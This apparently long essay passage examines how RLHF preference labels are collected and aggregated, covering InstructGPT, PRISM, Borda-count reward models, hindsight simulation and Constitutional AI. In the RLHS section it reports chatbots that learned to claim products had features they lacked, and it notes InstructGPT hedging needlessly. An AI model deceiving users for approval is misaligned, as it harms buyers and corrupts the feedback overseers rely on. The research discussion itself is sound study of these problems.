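Most of the prompts the labellers worked on came from customers who had tried early versions of the model on OpenAI's website. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees, so people connected to the company influenced what the model learned to answer. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

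OpenAI chose annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement or more with their own answers, without applying the cutoff strictly. They also graded replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Only 19 annotators answered a later survey about themselves, of whom 17 had a university degree, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, followed by Americans.

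The instructions also shaped the labels. OpenAI told annotators labelling training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluation because the researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The same response could therefore be preferred in training but not in evaluation. The researchers also told annotators to reward humility about what a model can know, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

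To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator rank the four to nine responses to each prompt. Annotators agreed about 73% of the time, so a different annotator would have reversed many of the labels.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether they had only captured the tastes of 40 people. They hired a second group without the screening test, and these people preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Reward models also predicted the choices of new annotators almost as well (69.6%) as those of the annotators they were trained on (72.4%). These results are good evidence that InstructGPT was better in ways many people would recognise. They are weaker evidence about values, because the second group came from the same two suppliers, and because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, which people with opposed moral views can agree is a fault.

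### The same decisions in PRISM

Most of these decisions went differently in PRISM:

| Decision | InstructGPT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly from early customers | Participants wrote their own, many of them about values or controversies |
| Candidate responses | Four to nine from OpenAI's models | Up to four from a pool of 21 models |
| Recruitment | About 40 contractors who passed a test | 1,500 people, with quotas for different parts of the world |
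| Instructions | Put helpfulness first | No definition of a good response |
| Combining verdicts | Usually one annotator per prompt | Each rating stays linked to the person who gave it |

PRISM's results still depend on how Kirk and colleagues recruited participants. They wanted samples that matched the census in age, sex and ethnicity, but Prolific offered these only for Britain and the United States, and only with at least 300 people each. They recruited everyone else through 33 separate national studies. They acknowledge that the British and American samples tilt the dataset towards two countries that AI research already over-represents.

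PRISM sorted participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and found that instructing people to discuss values or a controversy significantly changed which topics came up. Participants' backgrounds also affected the topics, but people of many backgrounds contributed to every one. A developer who used PRISM to train an assistant would give more weight to arguments about politics and religion, and less to the emails and recipes that ordinary users may ask for.

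### Three roles for an annotator

Whether OpenAI was right to screen annotators for agreement depends on what it hired them to do. Coyne describes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. If they reach a different verdict, the developer can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Annotators know something that the developer does not, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. The developer should take their verdicts seriously, but may still find better evidence elsewhere.
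- **Authority.** Annotators decide on behalf of the public. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it mistaken.

Coyne considers InstructGPT mainly a case of extension. He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

A disputed label shows how much the role matters. One PRISM participant wrote of their frustration when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Suppose another model agrees, plays the parent and makes hostile remarks. A developer wants annotators to label this response as harmful or harmless. Following Coyne's framework, the developer could set up the task in four ways, because the evidence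 role has two versions:

| | Extension | Evidence about harm | Evidence about opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People who agree with the developer on test cases | Therapists, and people who have come out to hostile families | A representative sample | A random, representative panel |
| Question | "Does this break company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this likely to hurt the user?" | "Would most people here find this harmful?" | "Should the assistant be allowed to do this?" |
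| Quality check | Compare labels with the developer's | See whether annotators agree | See whether the sample matches the population | See whether the selection was fair |
| Combined result | One verdict | Usually the majority verdict | The percentage on each side | Depends on a voting rule that itself needs a defence |

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call the response harmful. Under the first role, a developer who thinks rehearsal is useful can treat those 60 labels as errors. Under the last, the panel has decided by majority rule, and the developer must stop the model from playing the parent. If the question is what the public thinks, the correct answer is 60%, and a single label of "harmful" loses most of that information.

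If the question is whether the response hurts people, the majority's answer may be good evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that when voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But adding voters doesn't correct a mistake they share. If most of the annotators react to the hostile words and have never heard of rehearsing a difficult conversation, a thousand more like them will give the same wrong answer.

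In its instructions, OpenAI asked annotators whether outputs were "harmless" without specifying by whose standard. Coyne points out that annotators given such instructions cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Some of their disagreement may therefore be measurement error.

He also warns against combining roles that conflict. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with it cannot then claim that the public made the decision, since it would appear to share responsibility for the assistant's behaviour while keeping control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, counts both because the jurors have heard the evidence and because the court chose them fairly.

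Coyne recommends different labelling processes for different kinds of question. A company can decide its assistant's tone, experts can judge a drug dose, and a representative sample can report whether a word is offensive. On political controversies, where reasonable people disagree about what the assistant should do, he favours letting the public decide. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which process each question goes to and how to weigh the answers. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A developer would probably send that question to medical experts, while the participant might consider it political.

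### What could give annotators authority

Nobody gains authority over other people's software just by taking a labelling job. Coyne suggests that a group of annotators could gain some authority if it were a random or representative sample of the population, as in proposals to choose legislators by lottery, and if the developer agreed to follow its decisions.

One objection is that the developer hires the panel, writes its questions and can dismiss it. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent bodies and then accept their supervision. But a government often has to change a law in public to abolish such a body. A company could drop an inconvenient panel without telling anyone, unless a binding commitment or a regulator required it to keep the panel.

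It is also unclear whom the panel should represent. A sample that matches the American census arguably represents Americans, but not a user in Lagos. People who never use the assistant may have a stake too, such as the parent in the rehearsal or the café owner's business partner. Each of these groups would need a different panel, and those panels could reach opposite decisions.

PRISM's participants do not meet Coyne's conditions. All were English-speaking Prolific workers, and no developer had promised to follow their ratings. Their answers can be valuable evidence of what people think, but no one is obliged to follow them. The same is true of thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users who don't know how a company will use them.

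Some decisions don't need public authority. Coyne accepts that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product responds. Leaving a decision with the company also makes it clear who is to blame when the assistant causes harm.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Any panel with authority would need a rule for counting its votes. Standard preference training already contains one, whether or not the developer meant to choose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is unavailable to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions she received.

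A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last, and the option with the most points wins. Ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking each response by how often annotators choose it over a randomly selected alternative.

Suppose the café owner's request now has three possible replies: A is comforting, B warns her tactfully about the rent, and C does so bluntly. Among the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The results are:

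| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average share of wins | Borda points per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (comforting) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B (tactful) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| C (blunt) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40 and is the first choice of most annotators. But B has the highest Borda score, so it gets the highest reward. If A's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58% of the time, although they choose A over B 60% of the time.

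In this example, the tactful reply seems like a good compromise because nobody ranks it last, but it wins only because the developer also generated the blunt reply, C, which hardly anyone wants. Without C, the comforting reply would have won by 60 to 40. The choice of candidate responses can therefore decide the winner even when no annotator's preferences change.

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A gets the highest reward again.

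Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose some of the people who want comfort pretend to prefer the blunt reply to the tactful one. Each of them takes a point away from the tactful reply, and if more than 20 of the 60 do this, the comforting reply wins. A contractor who sees a few random pairs has little opportunity or motive to do this, but an organised group that cares how a popular assistant treats its cause might have both.

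### Strong preferences in a minority

Labels that ignore the strength of a preference can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant mentions the grant less often after training on their feedback.

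Suppose the information annoys each of 80 wealthy students by one unit and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 20 units. Including it gives a total benefit of 400 − 80 = 320 units, but loses the vote by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The rankings by vote and by average benefit do agree if the hidden differences are random noise of the same kind for every response, but the differences between these students are not.

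Asking for ratings would help only if one person's score of 90 meant the same as another's. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than simple choices are. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that counting the strength of preferences can also give fanatics too much power. An assistant that followed whoever felt most strongly could serve students who need a grant, but also people who intensely hate a minority. To give one group extra weight, the developer needs a reason that the labels cannot provide, such as the group's greater need.

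### What people asked for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used a list of about 50 values to sort what all 1,500 PRISM participants had written about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers, followed by a broad category covering helpfulness and friendliness, which appeared in 23%.

Most people who wanted truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained further had different ideas of it. Some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted to hear every side and judge for themselves, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. When experts agree on a question and a vocal minority does not, one reply could hardly satisfy all of these people. The study doesn't count how many people held each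 view, so it doesn't show how common these differences are.

Two other subjects divided people openly:

| | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 1,271 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 | 1,338 |

Some participants wanted a model that felt like a real person, and a few wanted it to appear empathetic even though they knew the empathy would be false. Others found this "very creepy" or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Some wanted guardrails to protect against harmful content, while others called such limits censorship. Participants agreed much more about whether a model should try to influence them. Only 12 wanted it to push a position, and 265 wanted it to avoid bias or leave decisions to them.

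Many requests came with conditions, which a preference label cannot record. One person did not want aggressive language unless the user asked for it, and another did not want the model to sound human unless asked.

These answers are a rough guide to what people want. They average 40 words, so participants probably wrote whatever came to mind first. Someone who did not mention guardrails may still care about them. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that RLHF erases the differences they found, but they did not train a reward model to test this.

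An exploratory analysis of PRISM suggests that recruitment affects which values a dataset contains. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for helpfulness and friendliness, and people with a postgraduate degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers made no predictions in advance, so these patterns need testing on new data. They also caution that PRISM has limited coverage of poorer parts of the world. By their count, it includes only one country in Africa and two in South America.

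### Whose opinions models reflect

If labels carry the values of particular people, a model trained on those labels might express opinions closer to theirs. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers to survey questions with those of different social groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues used almost 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Models trained without human feedback tended to answer like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy people. The researchers noted that this was consistent with what OpenAI had reported about its annotators.

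The match is suggestive, but OpenAI's report is based on the 19 people who answered its survey, and the published results do not cover their politics or incomes. OpenAI's researchers also wrote the instructions and screened annotators for agreement with their own judgments, so the shift in opinions could reflect the researchers' views, the annotators' views or both.

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. But people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer, so this result does not show that the models share any group's opinions.

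Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither isolated the effect of preference labels. The text a model first learned from, the developer's policies and feedback from other models could all produce the same lean. To measure the annotators' effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model on labels from different groups and keep everything else the same.

### Representative samples and experts

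A representative sample reproduces a population's errors along with its values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one mistake, and in two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but the results fit the earlier evidence that annotators miss errors that are stated confidently. For a question about a drug dose, a developer should ask a pharmacist, because the safety of a dose doesn't depend on public opinion.

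Expertise in recognising harm depends less on qualifications. A therapist may know how rehearsal affects most patients, while someone who has come out to a hostile parent may recognise a danger the therapist would miss. Coyne therefore distinguishes a diverse group, which contains many kinds of experience, from a representative one, which contains them in the same proportions as the population. Diversity matters more for finding harms. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 40 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of its members. A developer looking for harms to that group should deliberately recruit some of its members.

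But experts have no special right to decide how much risk other people should accept. A doctor can estimate how often a frank answer about a diagnosis causes distress. Whether patients should get that answer anyway is a question about values, and the doctor's view should count no more than a patient's. Similarly, an accountant can judge whether the café owner can afford her rent, but has no special authority on how gently she should be told.

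### When to keep disagreement and when to resolve it

Developers should try to resolve a disagreement about facts by finding better evidence. If annotators disagree because they understood the question differently, developers should rewrite it and ask again. Developers can learn little about values from either kind of disagreement.

Developers can often leave disagreements of taste unresolved. People who want a human-like assistant and people who find one creepy can each choose a setting, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that groups with different values might use different models. But settings cannot resolve every dispute about guardrails, because if one user can remove the limits on harassing somebody else, the victim's own settings will not protect her. In such cases the developer needs a common rule and a fair way to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the views of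 a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text particularly affects its members, and simple majority rule would not give them that weight.

Even when the assistant must follow one rule, the training data can preserve the disagreement behind it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A response that everyone finds acceptable gets a narrow range, while one that some people love and others hate gets a wide one. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

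| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model became safer only when each response was judged by the low end of its estimated range, which gives great weight to the people who object most. That policy is sensible for instructions on making a weapon. In the café case, it would count against the comforting reply, which 40% of annotators rank last. But it could also stop an assistant from playing the hostile parent, even if the rehearsal would help the people who need it, because many annotators would find the remarks harmful.

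## Collecting better labels

A reward model that estimates a range of scores is trained on the labels people have already given. A developer can also collect labels differently. The café owner would still choose between two replies, but she might see the pair twice, be allowed to say she can't decide, or learn how the café did before she chooses.

### Checks for stability

A developer can test the first premise by asking annotators the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people do not just remember their answer. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, in a later session if possible. They also suggest rewording some items without changing the substance. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response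 accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not work, because it adds a second criterion.

Suppose a developer pays five annotators $1 per comparison to judge 400 pairs each, including the café pair. The labels cost $2,000. The developer could add these checks:

| Check | Extra comparisons | Extra cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 20 pairs per person in a later session | 100 | $100 | Random clicking, weak preferences and changes of mind |
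| Repeat another 20 with the replies in swapped positions | 100 | $100 | A habit of choosing one side of the screen |
| Repeat another 20 with the request reworded | 100 | $100, plus writing time | Choices that depend on wording |
| Offer "equally good" and "I can't judge" | 0 | Fewer usable labels | Missing opinions |
| Ask how much better the chosen reply is | 0 | A few seconds per comparison | Close calls |

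The repeats add 15% to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a similar package adds 15–25%, though the costs in their worked example come to 7–10%. They allow two to four hours for writing 1,000 reworded pairs, or less than 15 seconds each, which seems far too little for versions that have to mean the same thing.

Different faults produce different patterns. This is how often four imaginary annotators would choose the same reply again:

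| Annotator | Same pair | Positions swapped | Request reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the reply on the left | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Finds technical wording reassuring | 100% | 100% | Less than 100% |
| Always picks the longer reply | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last annotator passes every check, and so would an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". To find such annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

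The developer also has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. If people must match their earlier choice on at least 15 of 20 repeats, only about 2% of those who click at random will pass. But this cut-off would also reject about two-thirds of people who repeat 68% of their choices, the average in the three-day retest described earlier. Those people may have weak but real preferences, so the developer could instead keep their labels and give them less weight in training.

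Developers can also use the checks to improve the task. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks reserved for calibration. If the checks show in the first week that a question is unclear, the developer can rewrite it before buying most of the labels.

All these checks measure the labels themselves, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

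### Letting people say they have no preference

In an earlier example, most annotators with an opinion preferred the frank café reply, but the warmer-looking one got more labels because annotators with no opinion clicked on it. If annotators can say that they have no opinion, the frank reply's share of the labels rises from 42% to 60%.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option for this reason. They advise developers to track how often annotators use it and not to penalise them for it. But if annotators earn the same for every comparison, "unsure" is the quickest way to get paid. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner would show whether an annotator is using it to avoid reading.

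Letting annotators abstain can make the labels less accurate if careful annotators abstain more often than careless ones. Suppose 100 annotators compare a confident false answer with a hesitant true one. Fifty of them realise they can't check the facts. Of the other fifty, 35 pick the false answer. If the first fifty have to choose and split evenly, the false answer gets 60% of the labels. If they abstain, it gets 70% of the remaining labels.

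A single "no preference" button also combines different judgments. The café owner might think the two replies are equally good, that they are good in different ways, or that she knows too little to judge. Equal rewards suit the first case. They can mislead in the second, as the small-improvement argument shows, and in the third the developer should ask somebody better informed. Separate buttons would take little effort to add, though the developer would need to repeat some comparisons to find out whether people use them consistently.

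Asking how strong a preference is gives a rough indication of how reliable the choice is. In the three-day retest, participants repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones. If the random utility model is right, they would pick their favourite about 85% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.70 and 0.88, so a "much better" label should imply about twice the gap of a "slightly better" one. These estimates come from only ten people, but a developer could make the same calculation from a larger sample.

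How strongly an annotator prefers one response is different from how much the choice matters. An annotator may find one joke much funnier than another and one explanation of a drug dose only slightly clearer than another, even though the choice of explanation matters more.

### Separate ratings and written reasons

The café owner's one click on the comforting reply combines everything she noticed about it. Separate ratings give some idea of what influenced her and which standards she applied, which helps with the second and fourth premises. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written instead of asking about its overall quality.

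Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For a follow-up, HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators also chose between responses, rated how strongly they preferred their choice and justified it in writing. According to Lambert, the largest human preference datasets released in recent years belong to the HelpSteer series.

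Separate scores allow a developer to change the balance between qualities without collecting new labels. In the earlier café example, the frank reply scored five points higher on candour and the comforting one scored five points higher on warmth. If candour has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores higher overall whenever w is above one half. The developer could let each user set w. But a developer who estimates w from annotators' overall choices will still reward whatever the annotators clicked on.

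The scores may also influence each other, as they did for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. A developer could reduce this effect by asking one group to check facts against sources and another to judge tone, but would have to pay both groups.

People who explain a choice in writing can mention something that no rating scale would cover, such as "it told me about the rent without making me feel stupid". They can also reveal a belief that the choice alone doesn't show. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, people watched the car either crash or drive well, then wrote about the skills it still needed before comparing any videos. GPT-4 used these comments to score how safe each writer thought the car was, and the scores were lower among people who had seen the crash.

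Reasons people give after choosing are less trustworthy, since some of Wu's participants justified responses they had rejected. A developer can test whether such reasons add information by checking whether they help predict the same person's next choice. If the café owner writes that she chose the comforting reply because it was short, the developer can show her a version twice as long. If she still picks it, brevity was probably not her main reason.

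Asking people for their reasons before they choose can change what they choose. In a 1993 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Students who first had to think about their reasons chose different kinds of poster and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. They may have favoured qualities that were easy to describe. It is therefore safer to record the choice first and ask for the reason afterwards.

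### Who judges and what they know

The café owner has a personal stake in hearing that her plan is good. A stranger doesn't, so a developer could ask one to judge the replies instead, which might reduce flattery and so help with the third premise. Lambert lists this as an open question and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it. But the stranger doesn't know what the owner hoped to learn. The method is also hard to use in long conversations, because the next message has to wait for the stranger's verdict.

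Annotators may be wrong about what the system can do, which undermines the second premise. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about the system's known limitations, or periodically showing them its latest behaviour while they label. Neither method is simple, because annotators may lack the expertise to understand the limitations. Ideally, they would also know how well the system could perform after training, but nobody knows that during labelling.

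The human part of the study measured only labels. It also showed people one success or one failure, not a representative sample of the car's driving. A company could get annotators to approve of riskier behaviour by showing them only successful drives. A sample that included failures at their actual rate would be a better guide.

### Judging a reply after its consequences

The café owner could judge the replies much better if she knew how the lease turned out. Feedback given after the outcome is known addresses the second premise, because it corrects false beliefs, and the third, because it is closer to what she would endorse on reflection. But each label would take a year to collect, and letting people sign bad leases to get better data would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulated the consequences in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation).

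In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers of an online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also simulated the outcome. A comparison had four steps:

1. The customer, who needed a particular feature such as 8K resolution in a television, talked to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer decided whether to buy one of the products.
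3. The customer learned whether the purchase had the feature.
4. The customer said which shop's service was better.

For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on judgements made without the third step, as in ordinary RLHF. They used 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. The advice also covered restaurants and online courses.

A score called true utility measures how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who buys it scores 1, and one who buys another 8K set for $1,860 scores 0.77.

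In the simulation, a small model trained on immediate judgements had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The same model trained with hindsight had a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18.

The researchers then assigned 200 people to chatbots based on another small model, half to each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought something also decided whether to keep or return it.

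| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This experiment tested how the trained models behaved, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of labels. The first row is especially worrying for developers because people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one.

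However, the test used only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers assigned participants their needs. It is good evidence that hindsight can discourage a chatbot from lying about products, but it provides little evidence about what people value. Outside shopping, the results were mixed. Average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training without it. Sycophancy barely changed either way.

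### How much depends on the simulator

Even an inaccurate simulator can remove a chatbot's incentive to deceive. If the simulator predicts outcomes without using the chatbot's claims, a false promise about a television, for example, cannot improve the simulated television. When Liang and colleagues used the small model they were training as the simulator instead of a large one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

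But a simulator's errors can reward bad advice. Suppose three in ten cafés like the owner's survive, while the simulator predicts that six in ten do. If survival is worth 1 to her, failure −1 and not signing the lease 0, then signing is worth −0.4 on average in reality but +0.2 in the simulation. Evaluators who see the simulated outcomes would tend to prefer the comforting reply because it led her to sign.

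Liang and colleagues also prove that the further into the future a simulation runs, the closer the evaluator's choices get to those she would make if she could see the whole future. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step varies by at most 1. The future she doesn't see can then change the comparison by up to 3.1 after ten simulated steps, but by no more than 0.05 after fifty. The proof does not show that the simulation's predictions are accurate. Predicting a café's first year is much harder than the simulator's task in the shop, where it only had to check a purchase against a list of features.

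The simulated customer is another possible source of error. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

Even perfectly accurate hindsight leaves out what would have happened otherwise. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one and found that its racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal the chatbot's false claim. To prevent this, the researchers tested a version that gives the evaluator full information about every product.

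Real life rarely provides such information. If the café owner follows the frank advice and doesn't sign, she will never know how that café would have done. She might resent good advice because she imagines a success that was never likely.

### Training annotators to fit the model

RLHF assumes a rule for how people's wants determine their choices, and researchers usually try to make that rule more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to follow the assumed rule. This addresses the second premise, because the algorithm can infer people's wants more accurately when their choices follow the rule.

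Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose two clips of three moves both start six moves from the goal:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The vehicle collects two coins and ends seven moves from the goal | The vehicle collects no coins and ends three moves from the goal |
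| Points during the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Total if it then drives straight to the goal | −1 + 50 − 7 = 42 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |

The "partial return" model assumes that people add up the points in each clip, so it predicts that they will prefer A. The "regret" model assumes that they judge how good the vehicle's decisions were, so it predicts B. If people choose B, an algorithm that uses the partial return model may infer that they dislike coins. The difference between these models largely disappears when annotators judge single chatbot replies, but it could matter for long conversations or for AI agents that take many steps.

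The researchers taught everyone the scoring system and then tried three ways of steering their choices. They displayed the relevant total beside each clip, trained people to calculate it, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table compares each method with a control group:

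| Method | Target model | Did the labels fit the model better? | Behaviour learned from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the total | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the total | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training on the same task | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Training on the same task | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | Yes | Better |
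| Training on a different task | Regret | No clear change | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | No clear change | Better |

"Better" here means that the learned rewards more often led to near-optimal driving. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test. Each group had about 40 people for the first method, but only nine or ten for the others. The first method is also impractical for real requests, because the developer must know the true rewards in advance.

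How well the labels fit the assumed model did not reliably predict how well the algorithm learned to drive. In one condition, training made people's labels fit the partial return model better, yet the algorithm learned worse driving from them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that different rewards can explain the same choices under that model. In two other conditions, the driving improved without a clear change in fit. A developer who measured only fit could therefore choose the wrong protocol.

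Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model, but the question significantly shifted their choices towards the regret model.

### Whether easier labels are truer to values

A developer could get almost perfectly predictable labels by telling annotators to always choose the longer reply, but those labels would contain no information about the annotators' values.

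Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could rule out this problem in their experiment because they had taught participants the scoring system. They therefore knew what participants were trying to achieve and could check whether the learned driving earned a high score. The researchers aim to change how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves.

Nobody has a scoring system for the café owner's case. She may choose the comforting reply if a developer asks which has the better immediate outcome, but the frank one if asked which reflects better decision-making. She can be sincere and consistent in both answers. The developer's choice of question therefore determines which of the café owner's concerns the assistant will learn.

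This is acceptable when the developer hires annotators to apply company guidelines, the first of Coyne's three roles. It is misleading when the company presents the trained answers as evidence of public values. The boundary is not always clear, because people also adjust their answers without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

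To find out whether training has made labels more faithful, a developer needs a test that the training did not teach people to pass. Liang and colleagues' question about keeping or returning a purchase is one example. For the café owner, the test could be her opinion of both replies six months later.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of labels with different questions. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket may still be a poor decision. Asked both kinds of question, the café owner could say that she would rather read the comforting reply tonight but that the frank one is better advice. The developer would understand each answer more clearly but would still have to decide which one the assistant should follow.

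## Asking for principles and reasons instead of verdicts

A developer who cannot decide which question to ask the café owner could instead ask her for a rule, such as "Tell people the truth about money, but be gentle." A rule like this could apply to thousands of replies she will never read, and other people can read it and object to it. But somebody has to decide which reply fits the rule better in each case, and developers usually leave that to a language model.

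### How a written principle becomes a label

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of AI feedback, trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its own answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, described earlier, a feedback model replaces the annotator and compares each pair of responses using one principle drawn at random from a short list. Anthropic used this method for harmlessness but still relied on human labels for helpfulness.

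The feedback model's verdict can be a probability. Suppose the principle is "choose the more honest reply", and the model gives the frank café reply an 80% chance of being the better one. The reward gap is then ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of the frank reply. If the principle is "choose the more encouraging reply", the same model might give the frank reply only 10%, for a gap of 2.20 in favour of the comforting one. If the developer draws the two principles equally often, the frank reply's average label is 45%, so the comforting reply wins narrowly. It wins because the model's probability was further from 50% under the encouragement principle, not because anyone decided that encouragement matters more than honesty.

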